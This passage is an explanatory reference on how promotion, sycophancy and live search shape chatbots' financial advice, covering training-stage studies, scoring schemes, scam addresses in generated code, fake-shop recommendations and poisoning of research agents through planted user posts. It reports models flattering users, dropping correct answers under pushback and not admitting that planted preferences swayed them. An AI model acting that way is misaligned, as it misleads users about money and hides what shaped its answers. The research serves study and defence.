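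Flattery can also affect factual work. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions about company filings. The researchers work at Writer, which sells AI to businesses. On one benchmark, telling a model that it was wrong and suggesting another answer reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 87% to 45% but left GPT-5.2's at 87%.

Information about the user's preferences did more damage to most models' accuracy. The researchers invented beliefs and past behaviour for each user that conflicted with the correct answer, then added them to the prompt. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the same benchmark fell to 49%, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 83% to 24%. The models usually didn't acknowledge that the preferences had influenced their answers. Adding neutral text had little effect, so prompt length wasn't the main cause. An ordinary customer profile would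 probably do less harm, because the researchers designed these preferences to mislead.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a smaller effect with less extreme profiles. They tested 14 models on claims that needed correction or qualification but were not specifically about money. Adding a one-paragraph description of the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini, the same model that softened its fraud warnings most. A profile of a different person made little difference.

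In these experiments, the prompt triggers the flattery, but training determines how strongly a model responds. A chatbot that remembers a user's enthusiasm for crypto might therefore agree more readily the next time that user asks about a token. Models can flatter users in this way even without promotional text in their training data.

### Does flattery come from pretraining or post-training?

Many researchers blame preference training, the stage of post-training that rewards answers people like. This explanation is plausible in finance because training on users' ratings could reward a model's personality over the quality of its advice. *High-Stakes Personalization* (2026) cites an experiment in which users preferred extroverted chatbot advisers even when the advice was worse.

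*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical condition for this to happen. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training.) Sycophancy increases when flattering answers are overrepresented among the highly rated answers that the starting model already produces. A simplified version has just two kinds of answer, flattering and frank, with one reward for each. The standard solution then multiplies the odds of flattery:

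odds after = odds before × exp[(r_flattering − r_frank) / β]

The two r terms are the rewards, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. If flattery has a reward advantage of 0.5 and β is also 0.5, training multiplies the odds of flattery by 2.7. A model that flattered 30% of the time would then do so 54% of the time, while one that flattered 1% of the time would rise to 2.7%. Preference training can therefore amplify flattery, but only if the model already learned to flatter at an earlier stage.

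In practice, the reward for agreement seems to be weak. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the answers people preferred with the ones they rejected. The preferred answer was more agreeable more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one large dataset, 8.6 in a second and 1.5 in a third. This gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, traced three open models through each stage of training. Three separate tests measured whether the models abandon a correct answer when challenged, mirror a user's opinions, and flatter people who ask for personal advice. The table averages the three models' scores, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

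| Test | Base model | After instruction training | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abandoning correct answers | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Mirroring opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flattery in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training changed the averages very little. Instruction training raised two of the three scores and lowered the third. Yang and colleagues also searched each stage's training data for text that activated the models' internal representation of sycophancy. In all three cases, the four highest-scoring datasets came from instruction training. They call this only suggestive, because a dataset that activates a representation doesn't necessarily strengthen it.

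By contrast, Yao and colleagues found that base models rarely dropped a correct answer after a bare objection such as "Are you sure?", while every post-trained model did so more often than its base. Yang and colleagues had used a series of rebuttals that grew to include arguments and citations, and they judged free-form replies, whereas Yao and colleagues measured the probabilities of multiple-choice letters. A base model may continue an argument persuasively without a general tendency to give in.

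Even so, Yao and colleagues found one form of sycophancy in every base model. When a prompt already contained a claim about the answer, the models moved toward it, and they moved further for a professor than for an unreliable source. The researchers measured this movement separately from whether the answer changed:

push = log[p₀(own answer) / p₀(suggested answer)] − log[p(own answer) / p(suggested answer)]

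p₀ and p are the probabilities of an answer before and after the suggestion. If a model initially gives its own answer 80% and the suggested one 10%, its lead is log 8, or 2.08. If the suggestion changes these to 50% and 40%, the lead falls to 0.22. The push is 1.86, although the answer stays the same. The same push would reverse the answer of a model that began at 50% and 25%, because its lead was only 0.69. A model that starts with a large lead may therefore keep advising against a token even though a user's claim that "a top analyst recommends it" has changed its probabilities a lot.

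Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, provide the broadest comparison, with 741 saved versions from 30 lines of open models. In most lines, the models already yielded somewhat to the user before post-training, and later stages could raise or lower this tendency. In OLMo-3 7B, it rose sharply late in pretraining, when the developers added data containing instructions. An opposing opinion then raised the chance that the model would abandon its earlier verdict by 59 percentage points, up from 24.

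Huang and Cai found that post-training largely determined which questions a model gave in on, and two assistants built from the same base model often gave in on different ones. The study used moral judgements and factual claims, but the same could apply to questions about money, so an auditor can't assume that a broker's customised chatbot has the same weak points as another assistant built from the same base model.

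These studies suggest that conversational and instructional data are a more likely source of flattery than advertising. A sales page may praise its reader for acting early, but it rarely shows someone stating a belief and an assistant agreeing. Promotional text could still affect what a flattering model says by supplying arguments for agreeing with someone who wants to buy.

### Turning advertising rules into a scoring scheme

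One-sided answers are harder to measure because every sentence in them may be true. Advertising regulators face the same problem. In the UK, the FCA requires firms' financial promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading". In the US, Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, requires balanced treatment of risks and benefits and bans exaggerated or promissory claims. These rules apply to firms and don't automatically cover a general-purpose chatbot, but a person could score any answer about a product on similar points.

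| Point | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | Covers the main risks as clearly as the benefits | Mentions risk briefly or vaguely | Gives benefits only |
| Promises | Makes no forecast, or gives odds and reasons | Makes a vague optimistic forecast | Presents a gain as certain |
| Urgency | Leaves time to decide | Hints that waiting is costly | Tells the user to act now |
| Fees | States the main costs | Says only that costs exist | Omits relevant costs |
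| Interest | Compares alternatives and discloses known payments | Compares alternatives but omits a known payment | Names one product, with no comparison or disclosure |

The invented chatbot answer near the start of this reference, which recommended a tool like Best Wallet, would score 1 for balance because it said only that nobody can predict the market. It would score 0 each for promises and urgency, and 2 each for fees and interest. The separate scores are more useful than the total of 5 out of 10 because they show that the problem is what the answer omits.

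The last row needs care because a chatbot may earn nothing from a recommendation, even though the page it learned from earned a commission. A scorer can check the disclosure if the answer cites a page, but not if the recommendation came from training. The clearest sign of promotional influence is then an answer that names one product without comparing it to others.

Short answers leave out a lot, so a scorer also needs to distinguish brevity from slant. One way is to list a product's main benefits and risks in advance and calculate:

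slant = (benefits mentioned / benefits listed) − (risks mentioned / risks listed)

An answer that gives three of four benefits but only one of five risks scores 0.75 − 0.20 = +0.55, while a brief answer that gives a quarter of each scores zero. Saturn's strict marking would fail both for missing information, so it can't show whether the omissions favour buying.

Scorers also have to agree with one another, and raw agreement can be misleading when a fault is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

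κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two scorers each find urgency in 10% of answers and agree on 90% of all answers, they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa is then only 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. A study should therefore report kappa for each point and include enough pushy answers to test the scorers properly.

Existing studies cover parts of this scheme. Powdthavee's warning score measures balance in detail, and he used it to show that models can warn strongly about fraud but more weakly about ordinary risky investments. Raconteur, a British business publication, describes a study of five chatbots by PsyFi Money, a financial comparison site. The scoring criteria included accuracy on prices and compliance with local regulation. Grok did worst on following local laws and ChatGPT did best on regulation. But a ranking of chatbots doesn't show which sentences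 were unbalanced, and comparison sites often have commercial interests.

A high slant score wouldn't show what caused the slant. Promotional training data might lead a model to recall a coin's selling points more readily than its risks. Post-training might make the model add the same general warning to every answer, which would improve the balance score without telling the user anything specific about the coin. Almost any model will give a slanted answer if asked only for reasons to buy, so a study should ask neutrally for an assessment.

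### Advice based on one feature of the client

A balanced answer can still be wrong for the person asking. Ross and Lo (2026) tested for this in *One Size Fits None*. They generated 1,000 fictional clients with different ages, incomes, debts, goals and attitudes to risk, then asked four OpenAI models to build each client a portfolio from 20 products. To measure how much each client detail mattered, they trained a simple statistical model for each type of investment to predict its allocation from those details.

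Ross and Lo call the main pattern heuristic collapse, meaning that a decision which should depend on many factors depends mostly on one or two. Their measure of concentration is:

FC = Σ s²

Here s is each feature's share of the total importance, and the shares add up to 1. FC would be 0.10 if ten features mattered equally and 1 if one feature determined everything.

For GPT-4o's allocations to shares, FC was 0.78, and the client's self-reported risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the importance. Risk tolerance accounted for 69% in GPT-5.4 Nano, 54% in GPT-5.4 Mini and 55% in the full GPT-5.4, so the newer models used more of the client's details. Requiring a web search spread the importance across more details for some investments, but it also led all three GPT-5.4 models to give different clients more similar portfolios.

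Some reliance on risk tolerance is reasonable. In a simple textbook model, the best share of a portfolio to put into a risky asset is:

w = (expected return − safe return) / (γ × σ²)

The term γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk, and σ is the asset's volatility. If shares are expected to return 4 percentage points more than cash and have 20% volatility, an investor with γ = 2 should hold 50% in shares and one with γ = 4 should hold 25%. The formula doesn't include age, income or debt.

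However, the formula leaves out future wages, upcoming bills and the chance of needing the money early. Ross and Lo argue that suitable advice has to consider both a client's willingness to take risks and their capacity to bear losses. A 30-year-old with secure work and a 70-year-old with large debts may both call themselves aggressive investors, but a crash would hurt the 70-year-old far more.

The models could have learned this shortcut from their training corpus, because many popular guides sort readers into cautious, moderate and aggressive investors. Banks, journalists and textbooks use the same labels, though, so the shortcut need not come from promotional content. The prompt may also have encouraged it by presenting risk tolerance as one of four ready-made categories. Ross and Lo didn't test these explanations, and they tested only one developer's models, so the pattern may be weaker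 or stronger in other developers' models.

Models can also respond to details that should matter less. In the University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, researchers gave seven chatbots the same financial scenarios and changed only the client's race and gender. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans. These differences probably came from associations learned in training. Ross and Lo's clients had no stated race or gender, so their analysis couldn't have detected this.

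Promotion can also affect a chatbot's advice through the user, because chatbots rely heavily on self-reported risk tolerance. Ross and Lo note that investors tend to overstate their tolerance when markets are rising. Someone who has just read ten enthusiastic articles about a cryptocurrency may do the same, and a chatbot would then recommend a riskier portfolio even if its training data contained no promotion. Researchers could test this by showing volunteers either promotional or neutral articles before they describe themselves to the chatbot, then comparing the portfolios it recommends.

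## Do scam links and paid placements come from training or from live search?

Scam links and paid placements could come from either training or live search, and a chatbot's answer alone rarely shows which. The best evidence on training concerns scam addresses in computer code, and the best evidence on live search concerns fake shops. Neither directly measures paid placements for financial products.

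### How the two routes differ

Scam links and paid placements reach users slowly through training. A page has to be online when a crawler visits and pass the filters, and then a developer has to train and release a model. A three-month presale of a crypto token would probably be over before any model trained on pages about it reached the public. Once released, a model can stay in use for years. GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023, for example, and researchers were still testing the model in November 2025.

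Live search can pick up a new page much faster than training can. The British retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and no longer has an official website. TechSpot reports that scammers took advantage of this by setting up cloned shops, which ChatGPT then recommended to people looking for the brand.

| | Learned in training | Fetched live |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach an answer | Usually months or longer | As soon as search finds the page |
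| If the page disappears | The model can still repeat the claim | The claim fades once search drops the page |
| Main remedy | Filter the next model's data or train the current model further | Block the page or rank it lower |

What a promoter gets for a paid placement also depends on whether it reaches the model through training or live search. Extra copies of a press release help mainly with training, while a single page that ranks well may be enough for live search.

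### Scam addresses in code written without search

In November 2024, a ChatGPT user lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency after running a trading script that the chatbot had written. The script sent the private key to the user's wallet to a scam service, and the wallet was empty within 30 minutes. Scammers had posted documentation for the service on GitHub, Medium and other sites that developers use, so ChatGPT could have found it through training data or live search.

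In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026) tested how often models without live search write code that contains scam links. They started from two public lists of scam sites, one focused on crypto users, and found 28,570 pages that still loaded. Language models turned the text of these pages into about 265,000 short requests, mostly the kind an ordinary programmer might make. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote code for the requests. Three scam detectors checked every web address in the code, and a program counted as malicious if any detector flagged an address in it.

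About 43,800 of the 1.06 million programs (4.1%) were malicious. The paper's headline figure of 4.24% is the average across 12 pairings of a request-writing model with a code-writing model. Neither figure measures how often programmers receive scam addresses in ordinary use, because all the requests came from scam sites.

All four models wrote malicious code for 3,150 of the requests. The researchers used these to build a benchmark of 1,377 requests, which they gave to seven models released in 2025. The last column of the table leaves out requests that named a known scam address.

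| Model | Malicious, all requests | Malicious, no known scam address in request |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 35.7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 48.8% |

These rates are high partly because the benchmark comes from the hardest 1% or so of the original requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best largely because it refused 40% of the benchmark's requests. On the 637 requests that all seven models completed, it wrote malicious code 22.3% of the time and GPT-5 25.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The study doesn't cover models released since then.

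Just over half the benchmark's requests (704) concerned crypto and other blockchain services. Trading platforms were the largest group, with 140 requests. Another 99 requests concerned conventional finance and investment. Chen and colleagues classified the requests but didn't compare failure rates between crypto and other subjects. Crypto's large share partly reflects the crypto list they started from.

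An earlier version of the study (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) used 1,559 requests and found rates of 12.7% to 43.8%. The researchers later removed 182 requests, mainly ones that asked for information or manual steps instead of code. The rates then rose slightly, so those requests had not inflated the earlier results.

### Did the models remember the addresses or make them up?

Without search, a scam address can come from the model's memory, from the request or from a guess. Of the 3,150 requests that all four models failed, 1,991 included a known scam address, so copying from the request explains some of the original failures. But the rates are about the same in the last column of the table, which excludes such requests.

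Guessing is harder to rule out. One request asks for a script that uses YoMix.IO, a service for hiding where bitcoins came from. The scam site behind the request had a different address, but ten of the 11 models wrote one based on yomix.io, which the detectors also flagged. In Grok's code, the address is labeled "Assumed" in a comment. A model that had never read about YoMix could have produced the same address from the name alone.

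Models do make up addresses in this way. Techlicious describes a test in which the security company Netcraft asked models for the websites of 50 brands. Of the 97 domains the models gave, 33 didn't belong to the brand. Five belonged to unrelated companies, and the rest were unregistered or inactive. Netcraft identified none as an active phishing site. A wrong guess about an honest company will therefore often lead nowhere, at least until a scammer registers the address. A model can also send users to a scammer by correctly guessing the address of the scammer's own brand.

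The agreement between models is also ambiguous. The four original models all produced addresses on the same 2,029 malicious domains, which made up between 54% and 60% of each model's total. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the web data that the developers have in common. However, the models also answered the same requests, and a brand name in a request could lead all four to the same domain. They agreed much less on full addresses, and 55% of GPT-4o's malicious addresses appeared in no other model's output. This may be because the models took the name from the request and made up the rest, but a real scam service can also have many addresses.

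A comparison of model sizes gives more support to the idea that models remember scam addresses from training. Google's Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters all wrote malicious code for about 46% of the requests that named a scam address. When the request didn't name one, the rate was 31% for the smallest model and about 40% for the two larger ones. The researchers suggest that small models more often fail to complete complex programs, but that should have lowered the smallest model's rate on both kinds of request. Better memory would help the larger models only when the request didn't supply the address, though they may also be better at guessing.

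The study is strong evidence that models can write scam addresses without live search. It's weaker evidence that they learned those addresses from scam pages, and it can't show what proportion of the addresses they learned. Because the benchmark is public, researchers could look for cases where the malicious domain shares no distinctive word with the request. They could also ask models for code that uses invented services and measure how often the models build an address from the service's name.

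The researchers also gave GPT-4o web search, and its malicious rate on the benchmark fell from 50% to 29%. They also told the model to check its addresses and refuse if any were unsafe, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of search. The model refused 208 requests, while the number of malicious programs fell by 284. Still, although live search sometimes supplies a bad address, it may also help a model reject one from its memory.

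Even without search, GPT-4o failed on only 50% of these requests, though it had failed on all of them about two months earlier. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model. Some of the drop could also be ordinary variation, since the benchmark kept only requests that had gone wrong the first time. If an update did cause the drop, developers can stop a model from giving a scam address it learned in pretraining without training a new model from scratch.

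### Fake shops in chatbot answers

Podqi, a company that sells brand protection, tested three chatbots in September 2026 by asking where to buy products from 151 brands. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Podqi found risky sites in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. The sites included shops impersonating a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned domains.

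Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, found that about 9% of 6,795 chatbot answers included a risky site, counting answers that warned against it. Of these risky answers, 57% recommended the site (about 5% of all answers), 34% included it without a warning and 9% advised against it. ChatGPT gave warnings most often, in 24% of its risky answers.

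Questions about regional shops and international delivery produced risky sites 16% of the time. In one case, Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and vouched for the goods. Questions about well-known brands produced risky sites about half as often as questions about smaller ones. If the same holds for investments, a chatbot would be more likely to give a fake address for an obscure trading platform than for a major exchange.

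Podqi has a commercial reason to find a problem, since it sells protection against fake shops. It also defines risk broadly, counting abandoned domains that may be harmless until someone takes them over. The test used prepared questions and didn't measure how many shoppers clicked or lost money.

The test can't fully separate the two routes either, because it didn't repeat the questions with search off. Some answers listed regional shops that the brands never had, which suggests that the chatbots invented them. But the share of risky answers fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds in September. A change in live search could easily explain such a quick improvement, although the companies may also have updated their models.

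Podqi's examples were shopping brands rather than investment platforms. The consumer group Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions, some about personal finance, and found some inaccurate and risky advice. The test measured the quality of the answers, so it doesn't show how often the tools link to fraudulent platforms.

When a chatbot fetches a bad page, the outcome also depends on whether the model trusts it. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test of nine models on a Christmas shopping task, with 6,156 runs in all. The models accepted a plainly fake deal in 37% of the runs, though Claude Opus never did. Developers can therefore reduce the harm by improving a model's judgement, even if search keeps returning bad pages.

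### Optimising pages for AI search

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of writing pages so that AI search tools will find, summarise or cite them. It mainly targets live answers, whereas Burns advised businesses on getting into training data. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) reports earlier findings that the way a page is written can affect whether it appears in AI answers. The evidence that GEO increases sales is weaker and comes largely from marketers' anecdotes and case studies.

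Answers from live search can also promote a company that doesn't exist. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) describes an experiment by Fractl, a digital marketing agency, in which models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs. Because the company was fictional, it had no real merits for the models to learn about in training. Fractl has an interest in showing that online content can influence AI recommendations, but academic researchers have found similar results.

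Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov studied research agents, which run many searches and combine the results into a report. They asked 176 questions on 11 topics and found that the agents often relied on the same few pages of user posts. Pages of user posts made up 17% to 23% of the URLs that three open agents retrieved and 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research.

The researchers then simulated what would happen if someone added a short promotional text to one of those pages. They changed the search results on their way to the open agents, so they didn't have to alter any real page. Topics included investment advice. The chance that a report mentions the promoted name is:

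P(mention) = P(page returned) × P(mention | page returned)

The altered text reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs. When it did, 38% to 51% of reports mentioned the promoted name. Multiplying the two ranges suggests the name would appear in roughly 22% to 39% of all reports. The added text could be as short as 13 words. In another test, the agents read whole discussion threads in which the promotion made up at most 4% of the text. When search returned the altered text, they still mentioned the name in 30% to 53% of reports.

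These figures assume that the promotional text stays online, but moderators may delete it. The researchers also couldn't run the full test on commercial agents without planting text on the live web. Excluding all user posts blocked the promotion but made the reports worse, because those posts also contain useful first-hand experience. An agent researching an investment without them might miss victims' complaints as well as promoters' praise.

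After an early version of the paper became public, several online communities reported that people had posted malicious content to influence AI answers. A medical supplement community changed its moderation practices in response. Crypto promoters have a similar incentive, because a single post costs far less than a package of press releases.

### How to tell which route an answer took

A user who suspects that a chatbot is repeating promotion can ask the same question under three conditions, starting a new chat each time:

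1. Turn search off. Anything the chatbot recommends must then come from training, from the wording of the question or from a guess.
2. Turn search on and save the pages that the chatbot cites.
3. Turn search off again and paste in a few pages. Do this once with independent pages that don't mention the product, and once with the suspected promotion added.

The table shows how to interpret the results. "Yes" means that the suspicious product or link appears in the answer.

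| Search off | Search on | Independent pages | Promotion added | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The model learned it, guessed it or took it from the question |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | The chatbot fetched it live |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | The model learned or guessed it, but other pages can override it |
| No | No | No | Yes | The model repeats the promotion when it sees it, but search isn't finding it |
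| No | Yes | No | No | Search supplied it from a different page |

Asking the same question 20 times under each condition and comparing the counts is more reliable than asking once, because answers vary. ConsumerAffairs reports that in Fractl's experiment, about half the recommended brands changed when the researchers asked the same question twice. Suppose a crypto wallet appears in one of 20 answers with search off, 13 with search on, none with independent pages and 15 with the promotion added. Live search is then the likely source. A difference of two or three answers could easily be chance.

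The question shouldn't name the product, because the model could just repeat it. The chatbot's memory of earlier chats should also be off. Some apps may search without being asked, so it's better to test through the developer interface, where it's easier to control which tools the model has.

Another way to check a suspicious link is to look up when its domain was registered. If the domain was first registered after the model's training data ended, the model is unlikely to have learned the address in training, so if it produces the link with search off, it probably guessed. If the domain is older, the model may have either remembered the address or guessed it. Even when a model clearly remembers a product, it may have learned about it from news coverage rather than promotion, and telling those apart would take a data ablation.

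## How could the effect of the training data be isolated?

The most direct way to isolate the effect is to train the same model twice, once with promotional finance pages and once without, and compare the answers. An audit of a finished model can't make this comparison because only one of the two models exists. If a chatbot praises an exchange too warmly, the auditor can't see how it would have answered if it had been trained on different pages.

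Access to the training data isn't enough to isolate its effect. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the political stances of documents sampled from open training collections with the answers of models trained on those collections, across eight policy issues. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. But the pretraining collections' stances also correlated with one another at 0.96, so a model would probably match another developer's data almost as well as its own. The researchers call the link associative rather than causal. A finance version of the study would have the same weakness, because every large crawl mixes promotion with other writing about money.

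### Searching for the text behind an answer

When a developer publishes its training data, researchers can search it for the wording of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute for AI's open models. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so software can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. The tool finds the longest word-for-word matches in an answer, keeps the most distinctive ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Searching 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 seconds per answer on one server with 40 terabytes of fast storage and no graphics processors.

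Counting also needs only modest computing resources. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) analysed ten collections totalling more than 35 terabytes, using one machine with 224 processors and a separate search cluster.

Searches are more informative when researchers start from texts of known origin. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched an open Chinese training collection for long passages shared with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or circulated. They found matches in 1.64% of the collection's documents, and in 3% to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. If paid press releases spread in the same way, a search limited to the wires' partner sites would miss most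 copies.

Exact search gives only a minimum count, because a curly quotation mark or a moved line break is enough to hide a copy, as *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search that also finds similar wording, and 95% of its queries on 1.4 trillion tokens took less than 0.3 seconds. According to *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches, so a passage it highlights may never occur as a whole in the training data.

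Even an exact match doesn't prove that a document influenced the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes. The phrase "past performance is no guarantee of future results" appears on both brokers' and regulators' pages, so a model could have learned it from either. Search also works poorly for omissions, because if an answer leaves out an exchange's fees, there is no phrase to look up.

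### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how an answer would change if one document had been missing from training, without training a new model. The basic formula is:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

z is a training document, z′ is the answer, and L is the model's loss on a text. Each gradient ∇L shows how small changes to the model's parameters would change that loss. H describes how the overall training loss curves around the finished model. It is far too large to compute for a language model, so researchers use approximations. The score is high when learning from the document would have made the answer more likely.

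Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked three approximations against retraining. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. They then took the test items that only the full model learned and looked at the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores. For the easiest grammatical pattern, up to 86% of these sentences contained it. For facts, at most 35% mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two.

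A search for the source of "this exchange is the safest" might therefore return any page that names the exchange, including reports of lawsuits against it. The method also takes a lot of computing time. Repeating these experiments would take about 730 hours on graphics processors, even though the models were small and the researchers scored only samples of about 5 million sentences.

Influence scores sometimes identify text that affects a model's output. In *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers planted false facts in training data, removed the ten highest-scoring examples for each subject, and retrained the model, which then repeated the false facts less often. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the real effects of deleting or reweighting data.

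Promotion is a particularly hard case for influence functions because they estimate the effect of one document at a time. If 5,000 pages recommend the same coin, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each page could get a low score even if together they caused the model to recommend the coin. Influence functions are therefore better for finding suspicious pages than for measuring the total effect of promotion.

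### Comparing versions of a model

If a base model already has a slant, its assistant version probably didn't get it from post-training alone. Testing both versions is easy when the developer has released them. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) strengthened this comparison by swapping the instruction data of two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as loss aversion. The pattern of biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data.

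This result points to pretraining in general, which covers much more than promotional content. OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as training data. Base models are also hard to test because they often don't answer questions properly. Ceron and colleagues got so many invalid answers from one base model that its correlation with its training data wasn't statistically significant.

Researchers can also compare models whose training data ends at different dates. Suppose promoters launched a token in March 2025. A model with data up to 2024 can't have learned about it, but its successor might have. To allow for general differences between the two models, researchers could subtract the change for a similar token that nobody promoted:

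effect = (promoted, later − promoted, earlier) − (unpromoted, later − unpromoted, earlier)

If favourable answers rise from 30% to 50% for the promoted token and from 30% to 42% for the other, the estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, which is 8 percentage points. This comparison only requires putting questions to existing models, but nobody appears to have tried it for finance promotion.

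The estimate would be wrong if the promoted token also received more news coverage, or if the new post-training affected the two tokens differently. The dates are also unreliable. Kong and colleagues cite cases in which models had information about events after their stated cut-off, and note that web pages can change while keeping their original publication date.

### Removing text and training again

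Data ablation involves training a second model without the text in question, which provides a comparison that an audit lacks. It is expensive, and the choice of replacement text can affect the results. When Tice and colleagues removed discussion of AI, their blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. They replaced these with repeats of other pages, so the filtered model was trained on the same amount of text, but only 453.5 billion of its 500 billion tokens were distinct. Its results could therefore partly reflect the repetition.

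An ablation also needs a control for the subject of the text. Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B additional pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text: news scripted by the state, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. All three made its answers more favourable to the Chinese government. Scripted news had the largest effect, and after 6,400 documents the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. Without the other two kinds of text for comparison, the researchers might have attributed the whole change to state scripting.

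A small effect from removing text can also mislead, because the text may still have contributed to what the model learned. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences supporting a set of facts, accuracy on those facts fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% in one model and from 20.5% to 17.3% in another. The models could apparently get many of the answers from other text or from general patterns. Similarly, removing promotion might change little if a model can learn the same thing from enthusiastic blogs. Promotion would then be replaceable, but it might still have contributed.

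### The missing experiment

The experiment could start from one open pool, such as the web text in Dolma 3. Researchers would identify promotional finance content using topic and format labels and a rating for commercial bias, then have people check a sample. They would then build four training sets of equal length from this pool.

| Training set | Text taken out | Text put in |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | None |
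| Promotion removed | All finance promotion | New pages on other subjects |
| Random finance removed | The same number of tokens of random finance text | The same new pages |
| Promotion doubled | The same number of tokens on other subjects | New finance promotion |

Training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 tokens per parameter, as in the brand experiment, would take 52 billion tokens. If 0.4% of them are finance promotion, each change would replace about 200 million tokens. The extra promotion should consist of new pages, because repeating the old ones would also test the effect of duplicates.

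The most important comparison is between the model trained without promotional finance text and the model trained without a random sample of finance text. It shows whether removing promotional text has an effect beyond that of removing finance text in general. By the earlier estimates, roughly a tenth of the random sample would be promotional, so the comparison would slightly understate the effect.

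Researchers would train each version with several seeds, which set the model's random starting values and the order of its data. Every model would then get the same instruction and preference training, and the researchers would test it before and after that stage with live search off. They would measure three outcomes:

- **Brier score on resolved questions.** These would be yes-or-no market questions about events after the newest page in the pool, from both rising and falling markets. A small model can't reliably state a percentage, so the researchers would use the probability it gives to "yes".
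- **Rate of yielding to a bullish user.** This is how often a warning given to a neutral user weakens or disappears when the user is keen to buy.
- **Balance of risk and benefit.** Scorers who don't know which training set a model had would count the answers that give an investment's benefits but omit its main risks.

Base models can't hold these conversations well, so for the last two outcomes the researchers could compare the probabilities the model assigns to two prewritten replies, one cautious or balanced and the other not, and repeat that test after post-training. They should also choose one main outcome in advance, because with three independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 14%.

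### How many prompts and how many training runs?

Suppose removing promotion reduces the share of one-sided answers from 20% to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, the researchers would need this many prompts per model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 900

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a fall half as large, from 20% to 17.5%, would require about 3,800 prompts.

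This calculation shows only whether two particular models differ. Two models trained on identical text with different seeds would also differ somewhat, and asking more questions would only measure that accidental difference more precisely. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls the mistake of treating such repeated measurements as independent training runs pseudoreplication, and recommends at least ten seeds. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), a data-filtering study with models of up to 7 billion parameters, counts each training run as one observation, however many saved versions of it the researchers test.

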